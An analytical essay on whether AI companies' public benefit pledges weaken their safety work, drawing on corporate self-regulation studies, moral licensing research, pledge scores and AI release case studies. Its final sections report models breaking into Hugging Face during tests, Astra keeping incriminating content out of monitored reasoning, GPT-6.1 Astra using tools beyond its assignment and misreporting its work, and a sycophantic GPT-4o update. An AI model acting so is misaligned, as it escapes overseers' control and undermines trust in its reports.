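Raghunandan and Rajgopal also find that rating agencies give the signatories higher scores. They object that such scores mostly reflect how much a company discloses, and have little to do with how often it breaks the law or how much carbon it emits. This objection is a good reason to give the violations more weight than the scores. It doesn't apply to the finding on Russia, which is based on whether companies left or stayed, but the effect there was small.

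Even if Dammann and Lawrence are right, a signal mainly reveals what a company was already like. An AI company whose founders care about medicine will probably both promise medical work and do some. Its promise would help an outsider predict its behaviour, but the company might have behaved the same way without it.

### What makes a pledge bind

Numbers and dates let outsiders check whether a company has kept its word, but outsiders may not check, and a company may not change its conduct even if they do. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme invited companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995, with public data to check the results. Economists still disagree about whether it worked. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite studies that found such voluntary programmes effective and others that found them ineffective.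 The effect of 33/50 is hard to measure partly because the law was already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals, which damage the ozone layer.

Responsible Care tried independent inspection as a remedy, requiring every member to obtain third-party certification from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect.

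An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that inspection can fail when companies choose and pay their own inspectors. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truthtelling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were typically higher. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. The limit was a legal requirement, so the result is about audits in general, not pledges. Nobody has shown that the same conflict of interest explains why Responsible Care's certification failed.

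The strongest example of industry self-regulation had the backing of a government regulator. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies, and government rules limited competition between them, whereas the few frontier AI companies compete fiercely.

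Campaigners can sometimes do part of a regulator's job. Delmas and Burbano describe a group that opposed polluting salmon farms in British Columbia and targeted Safeway, a supermarket chain that sold farmed salmon, because it had proclaimed itself a good environmental citizen. That claim made Safeway a more attractive target than a company that had promised nothing. The group bought a New York Times advertisement that parodied Safeway's slogan, "Ingredients for Life", and the campaign reduced the farms' pollution.

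Andrew King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and on clear and impartial evaluation. Many also use outside checks and have a forum for revising their rules. The fall in accidents under Responsible Care shows that a pledge can occasionally work without most of these features, probably because the companies wanted fewer accidents anyway.

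### What this implies for AI companies

The eighth White House commitment, to support AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, has no target, deadline, inspector or penalty. If AI companies behave like the Business Roundtable's signatories, the commitment should have little direct effect on anyone's work, so it should not move engineers into or out of safety work.

A more specific pledge, such as a promise to give a named group of hospitals a working tool by March, with public progress reports and a refund if it arrives late, would probably change what engineers do. Whether it took time from safety would depend on γ, as in the two-task model. So the pledges that could crowd out safety work are mostly the specific ones, which are also the most likely to do some good. Making benefit pledges precise would address the complaint that they are too vague, but it could worsen the competition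 for staff if safety promises stay as they are.

Safety promises also need a specific number, outside checks and a penalty for failure to have an effect. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of its computing power, but outsiders could not check whether the team received it, and OpenAI faced no penalty for falling short. The 2026 White House accord provides for external auditors, but the experience in Gujarat suggests that their effect may depend on who chooses and pays them.

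A benefit pledge with no effect inside a company may still affect safety by influencing people outside it. According to Board Agenda's *Business Roundtable stakeholder statement mostly for show, says study* (2021), Bebchuk and Tallarita think the statement's main effect may be to insulate executives from shareholders and head off action by politicians and regulators. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study of the chemical association's confidential documents that concluded Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Toffel and Short mention an explicit exchange, in which the Environmental Protection Agency shielded livestock feedlots from enforcement action in return for their taking part in a study of their air pollution.

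Suppose legislators are considering mandatory safety tests for frontier models but delay them for two years because of the promise of cures. During those two years, the companies do less testing than the law would have required. That counts as a trade-off between benefit and safety, even though no manager moved engineers or chips from one to the other.

It is hard to show that this happens. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that the Business Roundtable's signatories spent more on lobbying than similar companies, but say they couldn't test whether the companies signed to distract regulators. Legislators might have done nothing even without a pledge. A pledge can also invite scrutiny, as Safeway's did, if somebody can see that the company has broken it.

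Outsiders can't easily see how AI companies behave. King and Lenox could check Responsible Care only because the law made factories report their emissions to the Toxic Release Inventory, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent inventory, so a company that neglects its promises on safety or on benefit runs less risk of exposure than a chemical company did.

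Pledges can also substitute for regulation only up to a point. In a theoretical model that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger discuss, some companies keep to a voluntary programme because they would lose more than their rivals if it failed and the government stepped in. If legislators decided that the pledges were enough and gave up on regulating, those companies would lose that reason to keep them.

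## Whether companies that promise more good do less on safety

If benefit pledges crowd out safety work, companies that put more into medicine, science and education should do less on safety than otherwise similar companies. If benefit and safety work support each other, those companies should do more. If pledges change little, the amounts of benefit and safety work should be roughly unrelated after accounting for companies' size and wealth.

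### Scores for 16 AI companies

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on them, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The three indicators for the benefit pledge measure whether a company supports research on society's greatest challenges, helps train students and workers, and helps citizens understand AI. The three for red-teaming measure whether the company's own staff attack its models, whether outsiders do, and whether the tests cover every risk the commitment lists.

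The average score is 35 percent on both commitments. This is where each company falls:

| Benefit score | Red-teaming 0% | Red-teaming 33% | Red-teaming 67% | Red-teaming 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | IBM, Salesforce | Microsoft | Google, Meta | OpenAI |
| 33% | Adobe, Palantir | Amazon, Scale AI | Nvidia | none |
| 0% | Apple, Inflection | Cohere, Stability AI | none | Anthropic |

Anthropic got full marks for red-teaming and nothing for benefit, as the crowding-out view would predict. OpenAI is awkward for that view, because it also got full marks for red-teaming and did as well as anyone on benefit. (No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, so 67 percent was the highest benefit score.)

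A correlation sums up such a table in one number, from −1 if high scores on one commitment always go with low scores on the other, to +1 if they rise together in a straight line. Wang and colleagues don't report a correlation between these two scores, so the figures below are a new calculation from the table in the full version of their paper. Counting each indicator as one point, the result for all 16 companies is

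*r* = 1.94 / √(10.94 × 16.94) = +0.14

The number on top is found by multiplying each company's distance from the average on benefit by its distance from the average on red-teaming, then adding up the results. The two numbers under the root are the sums of the squared distances, one for each score.

| Companies | Correlation of benefit with red-teaming |
|---|---|
| All 16 | +0.14 |
| All except Anthropic (15) | +0.37 |
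| Members of the Frontier Model Forum (6) | −0.27 |
| Members except Anthropic (5) | +0.53 |
| Non-members (10) | −0.20 |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association for companies that build the most advanced models. At the end of 2024 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The correlation between benefit and red-teaming scores is positive across all the companies but negative among members and among non-members, an example of Simpson's paradox. Members average 50 percent on benefit and 67 percent on red-teaming, while non-members average 27 and 17 percent. Big frontier companies do more of both, or at least publish more about both, and this difference hides the negative correlation within each group. A critic of benefit pledges could fairly argue that the correlations within each group are the ones that matter, because they compare similar companies.

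But the negative figures depend on very few judgements. Anthropic offers courses on using Claude, but Wang and colleagues gave it no point for training because the courses weren't aimed at students, workers or the wider public. If it had received that point, the correlation among the six members would be exactly zero. Amazon received no point for selling services to businesses that use AI to develop drugs and save energy, because the services are commercial. If Amazon had received a point and Anthropic hadn't, the correlation would be −0.55. Among the ten non-members, leaving out IBM and Salesforce changes the correlation from −0.20 to +0.18. The two people who scored the companies initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements, so they could easily have decided one or two of them differently.

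Even the correlation for all 16 companies is very imprecise. If we treat them as a sample of the AI industry, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.38 to +0.60, which is consistent with anything from a moderate trade-off to fairly strong mutual support. The result also depends on which safety measure is used. Benefit scores correlate at +0.58 with scores on the seventh commitment, which covers research on harm to society. Because that commitment is vaguely worded, Wang and colleagues gave points for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, so a company that publishes a lot about its good works may score well on both.

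The scores have problems that more companies and better agreement between scorers would not solve. They measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what the companies do. For example, Adobe's staff red-team its image generator, Firefly, but Adobe gets no point because it is unclear which risks the tests cover. Yes-or-no indicators also don't measure how much safety work a company does, so a company that halved its red-teaming after signing could still score 100 percent if it documented the remaining tests.

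All 16 companies also signed essentially the same pledge. Their benefit scores therefore show how much each company published about keeping it, but can't show whether a bigger promise leads to less safety work. Testing that would require scores from before and after companies made promises of different sizes, and Wang and colleagues scored each company only once.

### Credits and credentials

Crowding out requires benefit and safety work to share a resource, but moral licensing doesn't. A medical programme with its own staff and donor funding could still weaken safety if it made managers feel they had already done their part. In the two-task model, licensing would lower safety effort even if γ were zero, because it would reduce β, the reward for safety work.

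*Does Working for a Socially Responsible Organization Make Employees More or Less Prosocial?* describes psychologists' two explanations for licensing. In the first, good deeds earn moral credits, which people can use to offset later bad ones. In the second, good deeds serve as moral credentials. They establish a person's good character, which makes anything questionable she does later seem legitimate.

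Suppose a manager who runs a malaria project has to decide whether to skip a biosecurity test. If she relies on credits, she knows that skipping it is wrong but feels she has earned the right to. If she relies on credentials, skipping it doesn't seem wrong to her, because she thinks someone who works on malaria obviously cares about people's health. Credentials are harder to guard against, because any check that depends on her noticing a problem would fail.

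In 2001, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller ran the founding experiment on moral licensing, asking people to choose between candidates in an imaginary hiring task. *Revisiting moral licensing*, in Peer Community In Registered Reports, recounts that people who had been able to choose a Black woman were then more willing to prefer a White man for a second job than people who hadn't had that opportunity.

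Moral licensing, in which doing good makes people feel entitled to behave worse, may require only the intention to do good, so a pledge could be enough. Bouwman and Indriawan (2025), in *Moral Licensing at the Top*, cite research in which people who expected to make a healthy choice later were more likely to indulge now, for example in chocolate cake. Executives at a company that plans to cure diseases in ten years might similarly feel entitled to do less on safety this year.

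### Large companies and their chief executives

Ormiston and Wong (2013), in *License to Ill*, looked for licensing in 49 Fortune 500 companies. Companies that had treated their stakeholders more responsibly later acted more irresponsibly toward them. The link was stronger in companies whose chief executives made a point of publicly displaying their morality. A press release from Wong's university, Nealon's *License to Ill* (2013), puts the rate at roughly one harmful act for every five good ones.

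That ratio is too neat to take literally, because it comes from a statistical association in a small group of companies. Ormiston and Wong included only companies whose chief executives had received a fair amount of press coverage, so their results may not hold for companies whose chief executives are obscure. Frontier AI companies have famous chief executives, several of whom often talk about benefiting humanity, so in this respect they resemble the sample more than they resemble the average company.

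A far larger study, *Understanding the dynamic relationships between CSR and CSIR* (Shao, Murrell and colleagues, 2021), followed 1,820 companies between 1991 and 2013. (CSR is corporate social responsibility, meaning good works beyond what the law requires, and CSIR is corporate social irresponsibility.) Companies that did more good in earlier years later did more good and less harm, which is the opposite of licensing.

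Shao and colleagues also found that companies that had done harm later did more good, as well as more harm. Perhaps they were trying to make amends or repair their reputations. This makes comparisons at a single moment hard to interpret. Suppose an AI company has a serious safety failure and, in response, announces a large health programme six months later. An observer the following year would see a large pledge alongside a bad safety record, and might wrongly conclude that the pledge had weakened safety.

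The panel's size and length make it better evidence than the sample of 49 companies, but it isn't decisive because it relies on a commercial database of social ratings. Raghunandan and Rajgopal argue that such ratings mostly reflect how much a company discloses, and that criticism may well apply here.

### Product recalls

One way to reconcile these results is that good works improve some decisions and worsen others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on US consumer product recalls in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Always Result in More Ethical Decision-Making?* A company that finds a dangerous defect in a toaster has to decide whether to offer customers a full refund or a new toaster, or something cheaper, such as a repair kit or a discount on their next purchase. It also has to decide whether to recall the toaster proactively or hold back and recall it passively.

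Companies with strong records of good works were more likely to compensate customers in full, but less likely to recall the product proactively. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily outsiders can judge each decision. Outsiders can easily see that a repair kit is worth less than a new toaster, so a company that wants to protect its reputation compensates customers in full. They have much more trouble judging whether a company should have acted sooner, since it can always say that it was still investigating, and a good record then helps shield managers from criticism for waiting.

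If this explanation is right, it matters a lot for AI, because outsiders can rarely judge many important safety decisions, such as whether to test for another week or look more closely at an odd result. Licensing would do the most damage to these decisions. A company might publish a thorough safety report and pay generous rewards to people who find flaws, while its managers become slightly more relaxed about questions that outsiders never hear about. The scores from the White House commitments wouldn't reflect this, because they are based entirely on what companies publish.

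The recall study has its own limits. The data end in 2014, and companies weren't assigned their good works at random. A company with a strong reputation has more to lose from announcing a defect, so it could hesitate even without any sense of moral licence. Recalls also involve products already on sale, whereas most disputes about frontier models are about what to do before release.

### Awards and green technology

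Bouwman and Indriawan studied chief executives who won prestigious awards from magazines and other bodies. Using American data from 2005 to 2022, they estimate that companies polluted about 14 percent more after their chief executive won an award than matched companies did. The effect lasted up to five years and was stronger when shares made up more of the chief executive's pay. In their data, higher pollution was associated with better financial performance.

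The before-and-after comparison is an advantage over most work on companies. But the awards mostly honour business success, so Bouwman and Indriawan have to assume that being called an excellent manager makes someone feel morally entitled. They acknowledge that other researchers blame overconfidence, or distractions such as writing books and joining boards, for what goes wrong after an award. A chief executive busy with a book tour may neglect pollution without feeling morally entitled to do so. The role of share-based pay also fits an ordinary profit motive.

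Chu and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to a beneficial-use pledge. They found that Chinese companies that developed green technology often did less for their employees or gave less to charity, particularly when the technology had won public recognition. Part of this could be crowding out, since money spent on green technology isn't available for charity. But moral licensing, in which people who have done good feel freer to do less elsewhere, also explains why recognition should make a difference, which crowding out alone doesn't. It would therefore be interesting to watch whether an AI company that won a major prize for a medical breakthrough then did less on safety.

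### Workers who hear about their employer's good works

Safety depends on ordinary staff as well as on chief executives. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 people for a real job without telling them it was an experiment. When the workers heard about their employer's good works, 24 percent more of them shirked. In an earlier version with more than 3,000 workers, they reported an increase of 20 percent.

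Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes an experiment in which workers transcribed images and received part of their pay in advance. They could cheat by keeping the money and doing nothing, or by falsely reporting that an image was unreadable. Some of them read that the employer would donate to UNICEF's education programmes. Cheating rose most, by 30 percent, among workers who read that the donation was "on behalf of the workers". In a second experiment, the employer moved part of the wage to charity, and cheating rose by 25 percent when it moved 5 percent of the wage and by 53 percent when it moved 29 percent. But those workers were also earning less, which could by itself have led them to cheat.

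Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, got the opposite result with workers from the same online marketplace. They hired people to make market research calls and report what happened. The workers didn't know that the researchers owned all the phone numbers and could see which calls they had made. Workers who had read about their employer's good works falsely reported 0.65 fewer calls, out of five, than workers who hadn't. Signing an honour code reduced false reports by a similar amount, 0.54 calls. Neither stopped workers from claiming bonuses they hadn't earned. Reading about the good works probably reduced false reports because people feel worse about lying to an employer they believe is doing good, as Burbano and Chiles found in a survey of about 200 full-time employees.

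Burbano and Chiles also criticise List and Momeni's earlier experiment. The main results in the working paper were statistically significant only when the message gave workers credit for the donation, and Burbano and Chiles think few real companies talk that way. So licensing may depend on whether staff see the good works as their own or as their employer's. AI companies probably encourage staff to see the mission as their own more than a typical employer does, so their messages are probably closer to the wording that led to cheating.

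But staff who believe in the mission might respond differently. The study that sets out credits and credentials also reports two field studies and an experiment on people who work for socially responsible organisations. Those who found their work meaningful did more to help others, while those who didn't did less. Safety researchers, many of whom chose the job out of concern about AI, probably belong mostly to the first group. Staff who took the job for the salary and shares might belong to the second.

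A pledge can also change who applies. Chicago Booth describes an experiment in which mentioning a social purpose raised interest in a data-entry job by 26 percent, while raising the pay from $11 to $15 an hour raised it by 33 percent. The people who came for the social purpose also worked faster and for longer. If benefit pledges attract conscientious people who are then careful about safety, that would support the view that benefit and safety go together. But nobody in the experiment had to choose between speed and safety, and a safety team doesn't always need faster work.

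In both field experiments, the victim of misconduct was the employer, so neither is a good model of neglected safety work. When an engineer skips a safety test to meet a launch date, her employer may be pleased, at least for a while, and the risk falls on other people. A sense of obligation to a good employer could make her more honest about the results but also less willing to delay the launch.

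### How well licensing replicates

Most of the evidence for licensing comes from laboratory experiments on individuals, and much of it is weak. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. If we picked one person who had just done something good and one who hadn't, the first would behave worse about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

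The studies were also too small. An experiment needs about 330 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the average study in the review had 81. When studies are this small, many of those that find an effect do so partly by luck, and journals are more likely to publish those. Blanken and colleagues found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that the true effect is smaller than their estimate.

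Well-known experiments on moral licensing have replicated poorly. In 2009, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin reported that people who wrote about their own good qualities then gave less to charity, but each group had only 14 to 17 people. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* describes new versions with 105, 150 and 940 participants, none of which confirmed the result. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, note that several large replications found either no effect or a much smaller one than the earlier reviews had.

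The most recent review, *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable to the licensing hypothesis. It combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The researchers had predicted that licensing would be stronger when participants were observed, and it was, at 0.65 standard deviations compared with 0.13 for unobserved participants. After correcting for publication bias, they still found moderate evidence of licensing among observed participants. If they're right, licensing has more to do with looking good to others than with keeping a private tally of good deeds. This would make it more relevant to AI companies, which make their pledges in public and care what legislators and investors think of them.

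A long tradition of research on consistency finds that people who agree to a small good deed are more likely to agree to a bigger one, and that people who think of themselves as generous try to live up to it. In *Moral Licensing*, a talk about a project to retest the licensing effect, Donnelly (2024) lists conditions that might determine whether licensing or consistency occurs, but concludes that this is "not well-understood".

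Two of the conditions on Donnelly's list lead to conflicting predictions about benefit pledges. Good deeds that require no sacrifice seem to lead to licensing, and those that require some seem to lead to consistency, so a vague pledge ought to be riskier for safety than an expensive programme, even though the pledge takes no staff or money. But people also seem to behave consistently when they think of a good deed as a commitment to a value, and to license themselves when they think of it as progress towards a goal. A pledge is a commitment, so on this account it should encourage good behaviour, and the danger would come later, when the company announced that it had hit its targets.

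### From one person to a company

In laboratory studies of moral licensing, the same person does the good deed and then misbehaves. In a company, a chief executive may make the pledge, a medical team may carry it out, and a safety manager involved in neither may decide how much testing is enough. Licensing could affect that decision only if the manager drew moral credit from what colleagues had promised or done.

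Promising more good could lead a company to do less on safety in several ways. The chief executive may have the final say on both the pledge and the release, and may feel that making the first excuses less care with the second. Staff may take credit for what their colleagues do, and some experimental evidence suggests that people feel licensed to behave worse by the good deeds of groups they belong to. The credit can also influence people outside management. Bouwman and Indriawan cite research showing that shareholders, especially mutual funds, side with management more often after a chief executive wins a prestigious award. A board that admired the company's work on cancer might likewise ask fewer questions about its safety tests, even if every manager remained as careful as before.

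Companies also have defences against moral licensing that individuals lack. A written rule that a model must pass a test before release applies however virtuous employees feel. A safety team that had no part in the benefit programme is less able to treat that programme as an excuse for a lapse. These defences are weaker for decisions left to judgement, where the recall study suggests licensing is strongest.

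No published study appears to have tested moral licensing inside an AI company. Research on large companies, recalls and temporary workers makes licensing plausible there, but the results conflict too much to predict the direction of any effect, let alone its size.

An AI company could test this on its own release reviewers. Half of them would first read about the company's medical work, and then all of them would see a borderline safety result from an old model and say whether they would want more testing. The medical work should be unrelated to the model under review. Otherwise, reviewers might approve the release because they thought a delay would harm patients, which would reflect the argument from urgency rather than licensing. Some reviewers could also read a version that gave them personal credit for the medical work, to check whether List and Momeni's wording matters among people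 who make safety decisions professionally. Detecting an effect as large as the one in the 2015 review would take about 330 reviewers for a simple two-way comparison. That is probably more than any single company has, so several companies would have to run the test together.

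## How benefit claims have figured in AI release decisions

In a release decision, an AI company chooses when to release a model, who can use it and which safeguards to apply. If benefit pledges weaken safety inside AI companies, some models were probably released too early because someone argued that people needed them.

A launch supports the trade-off view only if the company claimed a benefit before or during the decision, the date or scope of the release changed, and somebody cut safety work or overruled the people doing it. A benefit that first appears in the launch announcement may just be advertising for a decision the company had already made. If the date and scope stayed as planned, the claim did not change the release. A company that releases quickly without dropping any tests has not traded away safety.

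Competition or revenue could still explain a launch that meets all three conditions, so each case also needs a check for both.

Publicly known cases are a skewed sample. Staff who are unhappy about a rushed launch talk to reporters, and companies announce their own delays. But if a manager says that patients are waiting and everyone agrees to skip a test, nobody outside the company hears about it. Public cases can therefore show how benefit claims have been used in particular decisions, but not how often they are used that way.

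### GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and speech, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressure to hurry through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks because OpenAI's leaders had already chosen the launch date. The staff finished the tests in about a week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

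OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It also said it had held back some of the model's multimedia features for further safety work. This last claim has some support, since in June OpenAI postponed the new voice mode by a month, partly to make the model better at refusing certain content.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's conference and that safety staff had nine days for testing. It also reported that a post-launch analysis found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, or the ability to change people's minds. In August, OpenAI published its safety report on the model, called a system card, which rated persuasion as a medium risk. OpenAI's safety framework allowed release at that level, so a longer test might have led to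 the same decision. But OpenAI couldn't have known that in May, so the rush still left the decision less well supported.

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-4o, Altman wrote that a key part of the company's mission was to "put very capable AI tools in the hands of people for free", and free users did get the model. But OpenAI had chosen the date long before, and the Journal attributed the hurry to Google. Free access may have made the launch feel more worthwhile to staff who were working late, but there is no sign that it set the timetable.

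### Shorter tests and late documents in 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, where it had once given them months. People who knew about the testing blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

OpenAI said that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is a reasonable reply for dangers that testers already know how to measure, since automation can run the same checks faster without making them less thorough. It is a much weaker reply for dangers that people discover by trying unusual things for weeks.

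Safety documents also came late. OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on February 2, 2025, and published its system card on February 25. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and published a short safety document three weeks later. Before publishing it, Google said that it considered the release experimental and had already tested the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Both companies had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do.

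Because the document was late, people spent several weeks using a model whose safety tests outsiders couldn't check, though the delay doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor. The companies' explanations were about the status of the release, and neither company argued that patients or scientists needed the model before the document was ready.

In another episode that spring, OpenAI overruled its testers. On April 25 it updated GPT-4o, and three days later it began withdrawing the new version because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but that it launched the update anyway because trials with users had gone well. It called this the wrong decision. The two-task model predicts this kind of mistake, because user approval is easier to count than a tester's unease. But user approval is more closely tied to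 revenue than to any beneficial-use pledge.

That summer, OpenAI postponed a new model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected to do good. It had planned to publish the model's weights so that anyone could run and modify it. A week before the launch, Altman announced a delay for more safety tests, the second of the summer, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. In the same message, he wrote that "we trust the community will build great things with this model". OpenAI delayed the release despite that expected benefit because it couldn't take the weights back once they were out.

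OpenAI didn't rush this model, which was free and so earned it little. That fits the idea that the hurry over other launches came mostly from commercial pressure, but a single case can't settle much, particularly as OpenAI also had rivals in open models.

### ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that can draw on a user's medical records and fitness data. OpenAI had made the case for it in a report a few days earlier, saying that about seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT took place outside normal clinic hours and that many came from places far from a hospital. At the launch, it said more than 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health. It also said that the product was meant to support medical care, not replace it, that more than 260 physicians had contributed, and that access would start with a waiting list.

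In February, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai published a test in Nature Medicine of ChatGPT Health's advice on how urgently someone needs care. Doctors wrote 60 scenarios, and the researchers ran each in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it understated the urgency in 52 percent of emergencies overall. For example, it advised a patient with a life-threatening complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two. OpenAI welcomed the research but said that it didn't reflect how people usually use the product.

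The harm from such advice depends on what people would have done without it. Suppose 100 people have emergencies like those in the study and all follow the advice. About 48 go to an emergency department. If 70 would have gone without the advice, it keeps 22 people away from care they need, but if only 30 would have gone, it sends 18 more. OpenAI's argument about access is therefore strongest for people who would have stayed home without the advice, perhaps because the nearest hospital is two hours away. We can't tell from the study how many such people there are, and its scenarios weren't a typical sample of what people ask.

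ChatGPT Health comes closer than GPT-4o to meeting the condition on benefit claims, because OpenAI made the access argument before the launch. But no public evidence shows that the argument brought the launch forward or that anyone dropped a test. OpenAI might have tested thoroughly and still missed this weakness, so the poor result afterwards doesn't show what testing it did. However, the Mount Sinai team published its results within about seven weeks of the launch, so OpenAI could presumably have run a similar study first.

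Competition and revenue are plausible explanations here too. Health is one of the main uses of ChatGPT, and Anthropic announced its own health tools within a week. To find out whether the access argument mattered, someone would need to compare the planned launch dates from before and after OpenAI's executives heard the argument.

### Defenders first

Some companies have cited a model's benefits as a reason to limit who can use it. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave large technology and finance companies, and organisations that maintain widely used software, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said it didn't plan to offer this version to the public, and promised participants up to $100 million in free use.

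The reasoning behind such programmes is the "defender's window", the time defenders have to fix flaws before attackers get an equally good model. If defenders get the model on day *D* and attackers get something as good on day *A*, the window lasts

*A* − *D*

A company can lengthen defenders' head start by giving them access to a model sooner or by keeping it from everyone else for longer. The benefit to defenders is therefore a reason both to move quickly and to limit access.

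Giving defenders access sooner can also mean less testing, so even a careful programme could face a trade-off. Limits on access compensate only partly, because they help keep a model away from criminals but don't stop it from doing something nobody asked for. During OpenAI's own tests, its models broke into Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) reported that one of them was an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

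OpenAI moved towards working with cyber defenders more gradually. In December 2025, it was planning a Frontier Risk Council to bring experienced defenders into close contact with its staff, as Coulton reported. Its defender programme, Daybreak, became important with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, and expanded its safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, in tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined several weaknesses to run commands on the underlying computer.

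OpenAI released Astra on September 3, after a two-week pause in some of its training. Business customers with Daybreak access got it first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. A few days is far too short to fix much software, so the limits on what Astra would do mattered more than the order of access. At launch, it handled defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from writing exploits (working attacks on a flaw) and promised trusted Daybreak users more later, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. This meant that defenders also had to wait for some of the benefit.

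By its own account, OpenAI also did more safety work for this launch. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes stricter isolation during development and a system that monitors every session in which Astra uses tools, which takes considerable computing power. But OpenAI acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor in one respect, because it was better at keeping incriminating information out of the written reasoning that monitors rely on.

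#### Flaws reported and flaws fixed

The argument from the defender's window assumes that defenders fix the flaws they learn about. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported a critical review of Glasswing by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. That makes about 4 percent fixed:

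217 / (217 + 4,866) = 0.043

If those fixes were spread over the roughly seven months since Glasswing began, defenders fixed about 31 flaws a month. At that rate, the remaining 4,866 would take 13 years. The real situation is probably better, because many of the reports may be recent, maintainers may fix flaws without anyone updating the ledger, and companies don't need to list flaws they find in their own products. Some flaws also matter much more than others, and sensible maintainers fix those first.

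Even so, the count weakens the case for releasing models sooner. At 31 fixes a month, giving defenders a model one month earlier leads to 31 more fixes, while doubling the rate of repair for six months leads to 186 more. A company that wants to protect people could therefore do more by paying for maintainers, or by having its models write and test fixes, than by shortening its pre-release testing. The count also supports limiting access for longer, since attackers who got an equally good model today would find most of the listed flaws still unfixed.

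In both programmes, the benefit claim came before the release and affected who got access to what. It narrowed access, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI cut safety work because of it. Of the cases here, these two programmes are the best evidence that a benefit claim changes a release decision, and they favor the view that benefit and safety can support each other. Commercial considerations may also have contributed to the limits on access. A small group of large companies is a good set of customers, a model considered too dangerous to sell attracts good publicity, and a company short of computing power might not have been able to serve everyone.

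### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

The model fell short in two ways, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises Jain's interview with The Wall Street Journal. It didn't follow its operators' instructions closely enough, and sometimes used outside tools and services for things beyond its assignment without asking permission. It was also more deceptive, giving misleading accounts of what it had and hadn't done.

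The main benefit OpenAI gave up was a model that could do more work without help. Jain said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behavior, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). OpenAI couldn't simply remove the danger and keep the benefit, because both came from this persistence. A model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but it will also sometimes get past an obstacle that someone put there on purpose.

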